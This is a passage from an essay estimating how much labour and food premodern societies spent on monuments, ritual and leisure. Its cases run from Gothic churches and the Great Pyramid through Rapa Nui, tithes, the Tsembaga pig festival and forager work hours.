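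Her calculation treats Johnson's upper limit of 0.5 per cent as if it were his estimate. If men made up 30 per cent of the 2.2 million people she assumes for England, his 1,315 workers were 0.2 per cent of the men, and the French share would fall to about 1 per cent. She also assumes that French churches were as large as the English ones, which is doubtful for 500 of them. But she divides by the population of all France, which understates the share in the north, where the building was concentrated.

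The architectural historian John James surveyed the churches of the Paris Basin, the limestone region where the Gothic style began. In *Funding the early gothic churches of the Paris Basin*, James (1997) dates each phase of work by the carved leaves on its capitals and prices it in units, six of which would pay for one small vaulted bay. Rebuilding Chartres cathedral after the fire of 1194 cost 5,645 units. Some 840 of the finer churches averaged about 320 units each, and two-thirds of the money went into smaller buildings.

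In *How many built all the churches?*, James (2002) converts these units into workers. He estimates what Chartres would cost today, divides its peak annual spending by modern Australian wages and gets 340 men. Since Chartres took about a tenth of the region's spending, he estimates that some 3,400 people were building churches in the Paris Basin in 1200. He multiplies this by five for the people who supplied them, by at least four for families and by three for churches that have since disappeared. That gives nearly 200,000 people, or a tenth of the population.

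James's total is the number of people who depended on church building, which greatly overstates what society gave up for it. A mason's children would have eaten whether their father built a church or ploughed. The 3,400 builders were about half a per cent of the region's men, or 1.5 per cent after allowing for lost churches. The estimate may be too low, because a modern builder with machines does more in a day than a medieval builder did.

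Denning's undergraduate thesis, *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?* (2012), gives by far the highest figure. She estimates that Gothic churches took 21.5 per cent of the Paris Basin's output between 1100 and 1250. This includes 1.5 points for the opportunity cost of unskilled labour (what those workers could otherwise have produced).

The other 20 points come from modern prices. Denning takes 1,472 churches at an average of 205 of James's units each and values a unit at almost $73,000 in 2011 dollars. The total is just under $22 billion, or $147 million a year. If that was 20 per cent of output, the region produced about $730 million a year, or less than $400 for each of the two million people James assumes. But modern building prices include modern wages, and James's calculation allows nearly 60,000 Australian dollars a year for each worker. Denning therefore seems to have divided a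 cost at modern wages by an income at medieval ones, which makes the share far too high.

The modern prices are also doubtful. An updated version of James's 1997 article puts the cost of Chartres at 830 million Australian dollars in one place and 83 million in another. I give the 21.5 per cent figure very little weight, but the 1.5 per cent for labour is close to the other labour counts.

| Estimate | Place and period | What it counts | Share |
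|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | England, 1100–1400 | Workers on large churches | Under 0.5% of men |
| James | Paris Basin, 1200 | Builders, allowing for lost churches | About 1.5% of men |
| Owen | Northern France, 1200–1250 | Workers on large churches | 2.5% of men |
| James | Paris Basin, 1200 | Builders, suppliers and families | About 10% of people |
| Denning | Paris Basin, 1100–1250 | Gothic churches at modern prices | 21.5% of output |

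A range of 1 to 3 per cent of labour at the height of the boom fits this evidence best. In Wu's model, with γ at 0.5, a society that moved 2.5 per cent of its land and labour from food to churches would eventually have about 5 per cent fewer people, and one that moved 21.5 per cent would have 38 per cent fewer.

Selection between families could hardly have affected so small a burden. The English estimates imply that a family able to avoid giving up 2.5 per cent of its income would outgrow its neighbours by about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent per generation. At that rate, the share of the population contributing to church building would take more than 20,000 years to fall from a half to a hundredth.

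### The Great Pyramid

The Great Pyramid at Giza, the tomb of King Khufu, is a harder test because it was probably the largest project of its time. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing two thousand years later, reported that 100,000 men worked on it in three-month shifts for twenty years. This is hard to believe if he meant 100,000 at a time, but if he meant 100,000 over a year, in four shifts, then about 25,000 were at work at any moment. The archaeologist Mark Lehner, who excavated a town of pyramid workers at Giza, reached a similar estimate, 20,000 to 25,000, by other means.

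Karl Butzer, in *Early Hydraulic Civilization in Egypt* (1976), estimated the country's population at about 1.6 million around 2500 BC. If 30 per cent were men of working age, Egypt had about 480,000 such men, and a full-time workforce of 20,000 to 25,000 would have taken 4 to 5 per cent of them.

Many of the workers were probably farmers who came for part of the year. The Nile covered the fields for several months each summer and autumn, when there was little farm work. Suppose 5,000 skilled men worked all year and 20,000 labourers came for three months. Building the pyramid would then have taken 10,000 man-years of labour annually, or about 2 per cent of the total. If the labourers would have grown nothing in those months, the food lost was mainly what the 5,000 permanent workers, 1 per cent of Egypt's men, would have grown.

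The split between permanent and seasonal workers is a guess. A logbook by an official named Merer, which Pierre Tallet's team found on the Red Sea coast in 2013, describes a boat crew carrying limestone to Giza and doing other state work later in the year, so at least some crews were not farmers who worked only when their fields were idle. Butzer's population figure is also uncertain. If Egypt had only a million people, the full-time share would be 7 to 8 per cent.

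Egypt kept up this level of effort for only about a century. Khufu's father used even more stone in his pyramids than Khufu did, but the pyramid of Menkaure, two generations after Khufu, has less than a tenth the volume of Khufu's. The average burden over the whole age of pyramids must have been much smaller than the peak burden.

### Short traditions and a lasting habit

Hunter-gatherers raised carved stone pillars at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey more than 11,000 years ago, and societies with no contact with one another later built pyramids, temples and giant statues. Monument building as a whole has lasted much longer than most particular traditions. Egyptian kings built pyramids for about eleven centuries, with long interruptions. The lowland Maya carved dated royal monuments for about six centuries, from around AD 292 to 909, and the building boom in the Paris Basin lasted little more than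 a century.

Christian churches show why it is hard to say when a tradition ends. Paldam and Paldam (2015), in *The political economy of churches in Denmark over 700 years*, find that the number and size of Danish churches per head fell throughout 1300–2000, with an extra fall of 9 per cent at the Reformation. They interpret this as declining religiosity, whereas Salvo and Weisdorf treat church building in Italy as a sign of prosperity. Population growth may explain some of the Danish decline, because more people can use the same old stone churches.

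This difference in lifespan matters for Hanson's argument because devotion to a particular king or saint may well disappear within a few centuries, but if another monument cult replaces it each time, competition has changed whom the monuments honor without ending the spending on them. Monuments recur in unconnected societies, and this needs an explanation that does not depend on any one religion.

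### Monuments as signals

One such explanation is costly signalling. A ruler who wants rivals to think he is strong cannot simply tell them so, because a weak ruler could make the same claim. He can instead do something that the weak cannot afford. If being thought strong is worth V to a ruler, a monument is an honest signal when:

cost to a strong ruler < V < cost to a weak ruler

Suppose a temple takes 50,000 days of labour. A lord with 1,000 men can build it in 50 days, but a lord with 200 men needs 250. If avoiding an attack is worth 100 days of everyone's work, only the stronger lord gains by building. His neighbours can then judge his strength from the temple, and both sides may avoid a war. The apparent waste is necessary because a weaker lord would also gain by building a temple that took little labour.

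Fraser Neiman applied this idea to the Classic Maya in *Conspicuous Consumption as Wasteful Advertising* (1997), which examines how the dates of the last monuments varied from city to city. The Maya are a promising case because dozens of rival cities fought and traded with one another. But the last dates are ambiguous evidence, because a fallen dynasty could not put up monuments whether or not its earlier ones had deterred enemies.

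Bercea, Ekelund and Tollison (2005), in *Cathedral Building as an Entry‐Deterring Device*, propose a related explanation for cathedrals, that the Catholic Church deliberately built more than it needed in order to discourage rival religions, as a firm might build an oversized factory to keep out competitors. Even so, Protestant churches emerged in the sixteenth century.

If signalling explains monuments, rulers who built them should have suffered fewer attacks or gained more allies than equally strong rulers who did not. Heavy building where there was nobody to impress would also count against the explanation. Egypt's largest pyramids already seem hard to explain this way, because the kings who built them ruled a united country with no neighbour of similar strength. They may have been impressing their own officials, but unless we can identify the audience from evidence other than the monument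 itself, the explanation can fit almost any monument.

Southern France fits the deterrence theory poorly. It was the only region in Buringh and colleagues' data that went against the downward trend of the fourteenth century. They suggest that the suppression of the Cathars, a rival Christian movement, may have set off a triumphal surge of building. The deterrence theory predicts that most of the building would come before the rivals were beaten.

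### Waste as insurance

The archaeologist Robert Dunnell suggested in 1989 that monuments could have been useful because they were wasteful. People who put food and labour into building have fewer children in good years, so there are fewer people to feed after a bad harvest. They can also stop building in a crisis and use the labour to find food.

Mark Madsen, Carl Lipo and Michael Cannon developed this idea in *Fitness and Reproductive Trade-Offs in Uncertain Environments* (1999). They drew on bet-hedging, a concept from biology in which an organism has fewer offspring on average, but the number varies less. This can help because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so long-run success depends on the geometric mean of the growth rates, which variation lowers.

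Suppose good and bad generations alternate. A group that builds no monuments grows by a factor of 1.3 in good generations and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 in bad ones. For a group that builds them, the factors are 1.15 and 0.83. The builders' arithmetic mean is lower, at 0.99 against 1.00, but their population falls more slowly. Over each pair of generations, the first group's population is multiplied by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the builders' by 1.15 × 0.83, or about 0.95. After twenty generations, the first group has 39 per cent of its original population and the builders have 63 per cent.

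This works only if the families that build, and so have fewer children, are the ones that gain in bad years. If each family has its own land and stores, a smaller family may survive a famine better. But if the valley shares its food, a family that builds nothing can have more children in good years and suffer no more than its neighbours in bad ones. Its descendants will spread, and only competition between valleys could then preserve the habit of building.

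A bigger difficulty is that the effect seems too small. In the example, building cuts population growth in good generations by 15 percentage points. Judging by the English figures, a burden of 2.5 per cent of income would have cut it by about half a point at most. Medieval churches and the Great Pyramid used too little labour to smooth out large swings in population, unless births responded to income much more strongly than they did in England.

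The hypothesis also predicts that people in unpredictable environments will build more, and that they will stop in bad years. Heavy building in the most dependable farmland, or building that continued through famines, would count against it. Salvo and Weisdorf found that short-run changes in income and population had no clear effect on the number of churches begun in Italy before 1861. This looks unfavourable to the hypothesis, but they knew only the century for about a quarter of their dated buildings and gave those a random year within it, which would hide much of any response to a bad harvest. Building fell after the famines and plagues of the fourteenth century, but poverty and a shortage of workers would have had the same effect.

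### Surplus that farmers would not have kept

Perhaps monuments added little to farmers' burden, because rulers would have taken their grain and labour anyway. If Khufu had not built a pyramid, he might have spent the same taxes on palaces or on a campaign in Nubia. Monuments would then reflect the taste of elites, which Hanson's argument allows for, although a rival state that spent its surplus on soldiers would have had an advantage.

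The Black Death provides some evidence that building depended more on the revenues of landlords, including the Church, than on what labourers could afford. English daily wages rose sharply between 1270 and 1440, so if ordinary people's spare income had paid for churches, building per head should have risen after the plague. Instead, it fell across most of western Europe, where landlords had lost income because labour was scarce and land was plentiful. However, the survivors had also inherited churches built for a much larger population, so they had less need of new ones.

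Evidence from the villages supports the opposite conclusion. Most of the money in James's survey went into smaller churches, and in the northeast of the Paris Basin more than ninety per cent of villages have a church with work from the boom. Lords probably paid for some of this, but village communities must have paid for a good deal of it. Owen describes contributions as officially voluntary but partly coerced by vivid preaching about Hell and Purgatory. Villagers who gave because they feared for their souls could otherwise have kept the money.

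The people of Reims clearly did not regard the money as already lost. James estimates that the cathedral took four-fifths of the region's church-building funds, while other projects declined. The townspeople revolted in the 1230s, and James thinks the demand for money may explain why they hated the work.

One could test this explanation by looking at what happened to farmers when building stopped. If they then paid lower taxes, ate better or raised more children, the monuments had been taking resources they would otherwise have kept, and the explanation fails. If rulers demanded just as much for something else, the explanation holds. Nobody has good enough records of Egyptian farmers to make this comparison.

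### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) is the most famous case of a society supposedly ruined by building monuments. Polynesians settled this small, remote Pacific island around AD 1200 and carved almost a thousand large stone statues, called moai. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their forests, partly to move the statues, and that their large population crashed before Europeans arrived in 1722. If so, a costly practice persisted until it helped destroy the society.

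Recent evidence gives little support to the idea of a population crash on Rapa Nui. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis for Rapa Nui* (Dylan Davis, Robert DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) used satellite images to map the rock gardens in which islanders grew sweet potatoes. It found only about 0.76 square kilometres of them, compared with earlier estimates of 4 to 21. Together with fish and other foods, these gardens could have supported about 4,000 people, close to the 3,000 or so who probably lived there when Europeans arrived. Other researchers have calculated that the island could have fed up to 17,500 people, but that doesn't show that so many lived there.

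Genetic evidence is consistent with the lower figure. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a severe population collapse in the seventeenth century, and their results suggest steady growth until slave raiders from Peru arrived in the 1860s. With only 15 genomes, they can rule out a catastrophic fall more confidently than a moderate one.

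The islanders also seem to have kept building for longer than the older account allows. In *A model-based approach to the tempo of "collapse"*, DiNapoli and colleagues (2020) analysed radiocarbon dates from the stone platforms that held the statues and concluded that construction continued after 1722. Their dates apply to platforms, so carving at the quarry could have ended earlier, and radiocarbon cannot date the last statue to a particular decade. European visitors in the eighteenth century saw many statues still standing, but islanders had toppled nearly all of them by the mid-nineteenth century.

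The statues probably took less labour than their size suggests. In an experiment by Lipo and Terry Hunt, 18 people with ropes "walked" an upright replica weighing more than four tonnes about 100 metres in 40 minutes. Some archaeologists do not accept that the islanders moved the largest statues this way. Thor Heyerdahl inferred from a trial on the island in 1955 that a dozen men would need roughly a year to carve a statue. At that rate, carving a thousand statues over 450 years would have occupied about 27 men at a time, or 3 per cent of the men in a population of 3,000. Moving the statues and building the platforms would have taken additional labour.

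Each of the three explanations fits Rapa Nui in part. Clans with separate territories could have used statues to show one another their strength, and the island had no powerful king to collect a surplus, which makes the third explanation less likely. Hunt and Lipo have also argued that statue building kept the population within safe limits. They would expect a fairly steady population, but 3 per cent of labour is again too little to have affected births much. To decide between signalling and waste, archaeologists would need to know whether clans built more when rivals threatened them or when rainfall became less reliable.

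The island's isolation also limits what we can learn about competition from its statues. People with little to spare kept building them for some twenty generations, but as far as anyone knows, every clan took part. Without a clan that put its labour into gardens instead, selection had no alternative to favour.

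## Spending on ritual

People eat much of what they spend on ritual, unlike the statues that the clans of Rapa Nui carved. If mourners bury grain with the dead, or a priest burns a whole ox on an altar, the society loses all of that food. If villagers kill pigs for a feast, they eat the pork and lose only the difference between the feast and the meals they could otherwise have had. If a farmer gives a tenth of his sheaves to the priest, the farmer loses the grain but the priest's household eats it.

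Many rituals destroyed little food. The ancient Greeks usually burnt the thigh bones and some fat of a sacrificed ox for the gods and ate the meat. Chinese families came to bury clay models of granaries and farm animals in place of real ones. When people buried real wealth, it was seldom food. Tutankhamun's innermost coffin contains about 110 kilograms of gold. To make it, Egypt used the labour of miners and smiths, and the grain they ate could have fed ploughmen instead. Destruction that left a whole people hungry, as in the Xhosa cattle killing of 1856–57, seems to have been rare.

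### Where a tithe went

Medieval Christians owed the Church a tithe, a tenth of their harvest and young animals. Charlemagne made it compulsory in his kingdom in 779, and France's revolutionaries abolished it in 1789, so some French families paid it for about forty generations, though they often paid rather less than a tenth.

A rule usually credited to Pope Gelasius I in the 490s divided church income equally among the bishop, the clergy, the buildings and the poor. Practice varied, and in late medieval Castile a third usually went to the bishop and cathedral clergy, a third to the parish clergy and a third to the church building. The crown then took two-thirds of the building's share, at first to pay for war against the Muslim rulers of southern Spain.

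| Recipient in Castile | Share of the harvest | What the society gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and cathedral clergy | 3.3% | Farm work by clergy, servants and makers of luxuries |
| Parish clergy | 3.3% | Farm work by priests |
| Crown | 2.2% | Nothing for ritual, since this was a tax |
| Church buildings | 1.1% | Farm work by masons, and materials such as wax |

The farmer lost the full 10 per cent whoever received it, but society lost less, because the clergy would have needed to eat anyway. Its loss was the work they would otherwise have done. Russell estimated that at most 3 per cent of males in England were in religious occupations. If all of them had farmed instead, and each extra 1 per cent of workers had added half a per cent to output, as in the earlier example, the harvest would have been about 1.5 per cent larger. Including masons, servants and bishops' horses would raise the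 loss, but probably still leave it well short of a tenth.

Under the fourfold rule, the poor would have received 2.5 per cent of the harvest, which could have saved lives in a bad year. They seldom got that much. By the 1530s, monasteries and other institutions had taken over the main tithes of more than a third of English parishes. The historian Alexander Savine found that the alms recorded in a royal survey of 1535 came to less than 3 per cent of monastic income, though later historians have argued for a higher figure.

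Even without enforcement, selection between families would have been slow to end the tithe. A family that kept its whole harvest would have had 11 per cent more to live on than one that paid, and on the English estimates would have grown 1.1 to 2.3 per cent faster per generation. If half of all families had paid in 779, and children had followed their parents, 28 to 39 per cent would still have been paying in 1789. Church courts and secular rulers enforced the tithe, so few families could gain by refusing.

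Wealthier people also left money for priests to say masses for their souls. The government of Edward VI dissolved England's chantries (endowments for such masses) and free chapels in the 1540s. The antiquary William Camden later counted 2,374 of them. If each supported one priest, these priests made up about 0.3 per cent of England's working-age men. Some of them also taught children or helped in the parish.

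### Temples as landlords

Egyptian temples controlled a much larger share of the economy. The Great Papyrus Harris lists the property of the temples under Ramesses III, who died around 1155 BC. The Egyptologist James Henry Breasted calculated from it that temples held about 15 per cent of Egypt's farmland and 2 per cent of its people. Hans Schaedel later argued that the list covers only the king's own gifts, and that temples held closer to a third of the land.

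Neither figure measures what Egyptians spent on their gods. The Wilbour Papyrus, a land survey made a few years after Ramesses III died, records soldiers, herdsmen and other smallholders farming plots on temple land, apparently for modest dues. Priests set bread and beer before the god each day and then divided them among the temple staff as wages. Barry Kemp, another Egyptologist, estimated that the granaries of a single royal temple at Thebes could hold enough grain to feed about 3,400 families for a year. Some of that grain fed people outside the priesthood. When rations for the men who cut the royal tombs came late, they stopped work, sat down at the temples and demanded their grain.

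Egypt's temples served partly as treasuries, so their wealth shows only who controlled the surplus. The ritual itself required the labour of the priests and their suppliers, along with any incense, linen and metal they used up, but the surviving records are not enough to calculate a total.

### The Tsembaga pig festival

*Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations among a New Guinea People* (Rappaport 1967) gives direct measurements of a feast, from fourteen months of fieldwork among the Tsembaga, 204 people who grew root crops on a forested mountainside. The Tsembaga had no chiefs who could order anyone to contribute, which makes them a better test of Hanson's argument than a people whose rulers collected a tithe.

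Their festival belonged to a cycle that began with war. When fighting ended, the men planted a sacred shrub called *rumbim*, killed all their grown pigs for their ancestors and allies, and promised the ancestors more pigs later. They could not attack anyone until they had kept this promise. Raising enough pigs took as little as five years if things went well, or more than ten if illness and injury required frequent sacrifices. They then uprooted the shrub and held a festival that lasted about a year, during which they invited their neighbours to dance. At the end they slaughtered many pigs, and they were then free to fight again.

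Just before the festival of 1962–63, the Tsembaga had 169 pigs, which ate 36 per cent by weight of the group's harvest of root crops. The burden was far lower after the slaughter, so the average over a cycle was smaller. Women did most of the work of raising the pigs. Rappaport estimated that caring for one large pig took about 45,000 calories of human energy a year. A woman ate about 2,200 calories a day and needed 950 of them to keep her body running. A few women kept four pigs, which took about 40 per cent of the energy they had left.

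The final slaughter of 105 pigs yielded 7,000 to 8,500 pounds of pork, or 70 to 80 pounds per pig. A pig that ate nearly three pounds of tubers a day for two years would have eaten about 2,000 pounds of them. People ate the pork, but most of the tubers' food value had been lost in raising the pigs. But some of the tubers were too poor for people to want, and pork supplied protein, which was scarce in a diet that was 99 per cent vegetable by weight.

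The Tsembaga kept about 2,500 pounds of this pork, or 12 pounds each, and gave the rest to between 2,000 and 3,000 people in other groups. If those groups held similar festivals, much of what the Tsembaga gave away would eventually have come back to them.

Rappaport also estimated that the land could support 290 to 397 people with very few pigs, and 270 to 320 with the usual herds. Pig-keeping therefore lowered the possible population by 7 to 19 per cent. This is the tradeoff in Wu's free luxury theorem, in which a society gets its luxuries by supporting fewer people. The actual population was below both ranges, so land was not yet limiting its size.

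### Did the festival pay for itself?

Rappaport argued that the cycle spaced out wars, kept pigs from overrunning the gardens and supplied protein when people most needed it. Outside festivals, the Tsembaga killed pigs almost only for illness, injury, death or war. The dances also let the hosts count their allies before starting a war, because the men who came to dance would later come to fight. His book *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968) made this the best-known case of a ritual that looks wasteful but has a practical function.

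Later researchers built simulations of the Tsembaga to test the idea. *Culture and human agro-ecosystem dynamics*, a 1998 paper by John Anderies, reviews them and reports that researchers could build models that supported Rappaport, but that these models were extremely sensitive to the choice of parameters. Because the results depend so heavily on that choice, the simulations show only that the ritual could have regulated the population.

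Rappaport's own evidence raises further doubts. He calculated that the territory could carry 140 to 240 sizeable pigs indefinitely, so a herd of 169 was not obviously threatening the land. Overworked women and quarrels over trampled gardens set off the festival. His food records cover only sixteen people, and he did not clinically test whether pork helped the sick. He reports that fighting usually resumed soon after a festival, and *Background on the Tsembaga*, a summary of the case, says that up to 12 per cent of the Tsembaga might die before the next truce. They might have fought more often without the cycle, but Rappaport had no similar group without it for comparison.

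Even if the cycle protected the land, a household that raised one fewer pig would have saved the work and still shared in the protection. Rappaport compared the dances to displays that, according to the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, animals used to adjust their own numbers. Most biologists later rejected Wynne-Edwards's idea because of the same free-rider problem. Pigs may have helped a family more directly, by winning allies and paying debts to in-laws, but the family would have gained that benefit whether or not the cycle protected the land.

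### Festivals on a dollar a day

Modern household surveys show that very poor people choose to spend heavily on ceremonies. *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2007) uses surveys from thirteen countries to study people who consumed less than $1.08 a day at 1993 international prices. In Udaipur, a poor district of Rajasthan in India, 482 surveyed households fell below this line. More than 99 per cent of them had spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival in the previous year, and the median household spent 10 per cent of its annual budget on these events.

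Banerjee and Duflo calculate that a typical poor household in Udaipur could have spent up to 30 per cent more on food by giving up festivals, alcohol and tobacco. In most of the surveys, people living on less than one dollar a day spent about the same share of their budget on food as those living on less than two. This supports Wu's assumption that people spend a fairly fixed share of their income on luxuries, and counts against models in which they buy luxuries only once they have passed a threshold.

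Festival spending in Udaipur is at the high end. In Pakistan the poorest spent 3.3 per cent on festivals, and in Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua few households spent much. Part of the gap arises because only the Udaipur survey asked separately about food for festivals. Part may come from a lack of other entertainment, since only 11 per cent of the poorest households in Udaipur had a radio, compared with almost 60 per cent of their rural counterparts in Nicaragua and Guatemala. But townspeople, who were more likely to own televisions, spent no less on festivals than villagers did.

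A modern Indian village is an imperfect stand-in for a medieval one. India's population was growing, so its people as a whole lived above the subsistence level, however poor they were. Vaccines, medicines and grain from other regions keep alive many children who would have died in 1300, which weakens the link between a family's food and its number of descendants. A one-year survey also cannot show whether families that spend lavishly fall behind over several generations. The Udaipur survey does show that very poor people do not automatically spend all their spare money on food.

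Families that spend heavily on ritual may get something back. Drawing on interviews and survey data from South India, the economist Vijayendra Rao argues in *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001) that weddings and festivals maintain the reputations and mutual obligations that help poor families cope with misfortune, and that they are also contests for status. If a wedding guest lends the host grain after a failed harvest, the expense of the wedding works as insurance. But one family can rise in a status contest only if others fall. If every family doubles its spending, their ranks stay the same and all of them are poorer, yet no family can safely drop out alone, as with the displays of wealth that Wu describes.

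### Demanding communes

The burdens a ritual imposes might also hold a group together. Wilson, in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, gives the example of a painful initiation, which nobody would endure without meaning to stay. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 30 religious and 53 secular communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the burdens each commune imposed on its members, such as giving up meat or tobacco or limiting contact with outsiders, and compared the count with how long the commune lasted.

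On average, religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. Sosis and Bressler found no such relationship among secular communes. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that strict demands alone make a commune last. As Wilson notes, the theory is not specific to religion, so an atheist commune with strict rules should have gained as much as a Christian one. Rees (2009), in *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, suggests that members of a secular group get only worldly rewards for their sacrifices, so they leave when those rewards fall short. The secular communes may also have differed too little in their demands for an effect to show.

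The result for religious communes has problems too. A commune that lasted eighty years had more time to add rules than one that lasted two, and probably left fuller records of them. Longevity also doesn't measure growth, since a shrinking commune of ageing celibates may outlast a secular one whose members leave, marry and have large families.

Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, measured cooperation directly in an experiment in Israel. They anonymously paired members of the same kibbutz and let each ask for money from a shared pot. If the two requests added up to more than the pot held, neither player got anything. Otherwise the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it between the two players. Religious men asked for less than other players, and the difference was greatest among those who went to communal prayer most often. The finding fits the idea that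 shared ritual builds trust, though regular worshippers may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Many of the demands in these studies used few resources. A man who gives up tobacco, for example, makes a sacrifice but saves money. If sacrifice holds a group together, competition between groups could favour demands that are hard on members but use few of the group's resources, instead of expensive rituals.

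### Human sacrifice

Human sacrifice destroys a life and deprives a society of a worker. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2016) asked whether it helped rulers keep their position. They studied 93 traditional cultures with Austronesian languages, a family that stretches from Madagascar to Rapa Nui. Priests or chiefs usually ordered the killing, and the victims were usually of low status, such as slaves. Some cultures sacrificed people only on rare occasions, such as a chief's death, while Hawaiians did so for many reasons, including the consecration of a temple.

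The Max Planck Society's *The dark side of religion* reports that 18 of the 27 most stratified cultures practised human sacrifice, as did 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 5 of the 20 most egalitarian. This pattern could arise because sacrifice strengthened chiefs, because strong chiefs ordered sacrifices, or because related cultures inherited both sacrifice and stratification from a common ancestor.

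To tell these possibilities apart, Watts and colleagues used family trees of the languages to estimate which ancestral cultures practised human sacrifice and which were stratified. They then compared a model in which the two traits changed independently with one in which each trait affected how quickly the other appeared or disappeared. The second model fitted the data better. Cultures with human sacrifice were less likely to lose their social hierarchy and more likely to develop rigid hereditary classes.

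The method assumes that customs mostly pass down with language. Critics such as the biologist Stephen Jay Gould have argued that cultures borrow from one another too freely for family trees to work. Gray and Watts (2017), in *Cultural macroevolution matters*, reply that in simulations, language trees kept their shape despite realistic amounts of borrowing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a chief could copy a neighbour's sacrifices without adopting any of his language. With about forty cultures that practised sacrifice, a few changes misplaced on the tree could affect the results.

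Gray and Watts say that the result does not mean sacrifice was good for the whole group. In a post quoted in *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*, Peter Turchin doubts that it was. He and his colleagues on Seshat, a database of past societies, argue that sacrifice served rulers at the expense of social cohesion, and that societies gave it up or broke apart as they grew larger. The two positions largely agree about small chiefdoms, since both hold that sacrifice helped those at the top.

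### Adaptive for whom?

A ritual can strengthen a group even when each household would do better by not contributing. Suppose a hundred households each give a pig to a feast, and the feast keeps the village united enough to prevent raids that would take 150 pigs. Each household ends up half a pig better off than it would be without the feast. But a household that withheld its pig would save one pig. If the protection shrank in proportion, the village would lose 1.5 pigs to raiders, of which the household's share would be 0.015 of a pig. Giving therefore benefits a household only if its neighbours would punish it for withholding by more than the difference, 0.985 of a pig.

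When a ritual serves a ruler, punishment alone makes obedience adaptive for his subjects once the system exists. A Hawaiian commoner who respected the chief's taboos, for example, was less likely to be sacrificed. He and his neighbours might have raised more children with no chief, but no household could choose that alone. So only competition with other societies or a revolt could remove the ritual, as with a fashion that neighbours enforce.

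Hanson's claim that poor people hold adaptive values can therefore be true of each household even if some customs make most households worse off. For the same reason, evidence of a benefit has to identify who received it. The commune study measures a benefit to the group and the Austronesian study measures a benefit to chiefs, but neither counts the descendants of the people who bore the burden.

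### Why ritual spending lasted

The most likely explanation for the largest payments is that society absorbed the cost. Nearly everyone paid tithes and temple dues, so few households gained an advantage over their neighbours, and people still ate most of the grain. The pig festival looks similar, since neighbouring groups kept the same cycle and its main measurable harm was to reduce the population a group could support.

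The exceptions mattered so little because selection was slow. By the English estimates, even the thousand years of the French tithe were too short for selection to remove a habit of giving up a tenth of income, though selection would have been faster among people closer to starvation.

Weddings and shared worship plausibly had hidden benefits, because families that paid for them could expect help from the people who saw them pay. But the evidence comes mostly from communes and kibbutzim, which were not near subsistence, and no study has compared the number of surviving children in families that paid for such rituals with the number in similar families that did not. It is therefore unclear whether the 10 per cent spent on ritual in Udaipur is repaid through help from neighbours or is a loss that every family bears because the others do.

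## Leisure

A medieval holy day took up time as well as food. Villagers who stayed out of the fields to honour a saint gave up whatever they would have grown or earned that day, and many took other days off that were not holy days. The value of free time is harder to measure than that of a pig or a cathedral, because an hour of rest is a sacrifice only if work in that hour would have helped to feed someone, and observers disagree about what counts as work.

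### How long foragers work

The best-known claim that poor people had plenty of leisure comes from studies of foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering. In July 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks recording how often the adults of a !Kung camp in the Kalahari Desert went out for food. He concluded that they needed only 12 to 19 hours a week to get all their food. According to Quillette (2017), he also argued that the share of !Kung over 60 compared well with the share in industrial countries. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, in *The Original Affluent Society*, used Lee's figures and a short study of Aboriginal Australians to argue that foragers were affluent because they wanted little and could get it with a few hours of work a day.

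If so, the hunting ancestors whose behaviour Hanson calls "usually adaptive" gave up a great deal of food for rest. But Lee's first count left out most of the work done after food reached camp, such as cracking nuts, cooking and fetching firewood. When he later added toolmaking and housework, the total came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. More than half of the women's hours were housework.

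Kaplan (2000) gathered such objections in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, questioning how hard foragers work, how well they eat, and what "work" and "leisure" mean when applied to them. For example, a hunter waiting out a rainstorm in his hut is not working, but he has not chosen to rest.

Later studies used much larger samples. In *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) compared the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, with the Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt and fish but also grow crops in forest clearings. The researchers counted everything connected with food as work, including making tools, fetching water and eating. By that definition, Hadza men work about 50 hours a week and Hadza women about 40. For a wider sample of forager societies, the researchers had to count only getting food and, where possible, processing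 it. Men averaged 33 hours and women 28, about twice the 15 hours that people often quote from Sahlins.

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, used the broadest definition of work, which included paid labour, producing and preparing food, housework, making things, childcare and learning. Their data came from anthropologists who visited eight small societies between 1972 and 1987 and recorded what randomly chosen people were doing at random times of day, making 45,019 observations of 863 adults. Among people who did no work for the market, men worked 45 to 47 hours a week and women about 53.

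| Study | People | What counted as work | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, first count | !Kung | Collecting food | 12 to 19 |
| Lee, later count | !Kung | Collecting food, toolmaking, housework | Men 44.5, women 40.1 |
| Kraft and colleagues | Hadza | Getting, processing and eating food, tools, water, firewood | Men about 50, women about 40 |
| Kraft and colleagues | Other foragers | Getting food and, where possible, processing it | Men about 33, women about 28 |
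| Bhui and colleagues | Eight small societies, no market work | All production, housework, childcare, learning | Men 45 to 47, women about 53 |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from definitions. Foragers spend fewer hours getting food than a modern employee spends at work, but food-getting and housework together take them roughly as long as a full-time job. They have some leisure, though much less than Sahlins thought.

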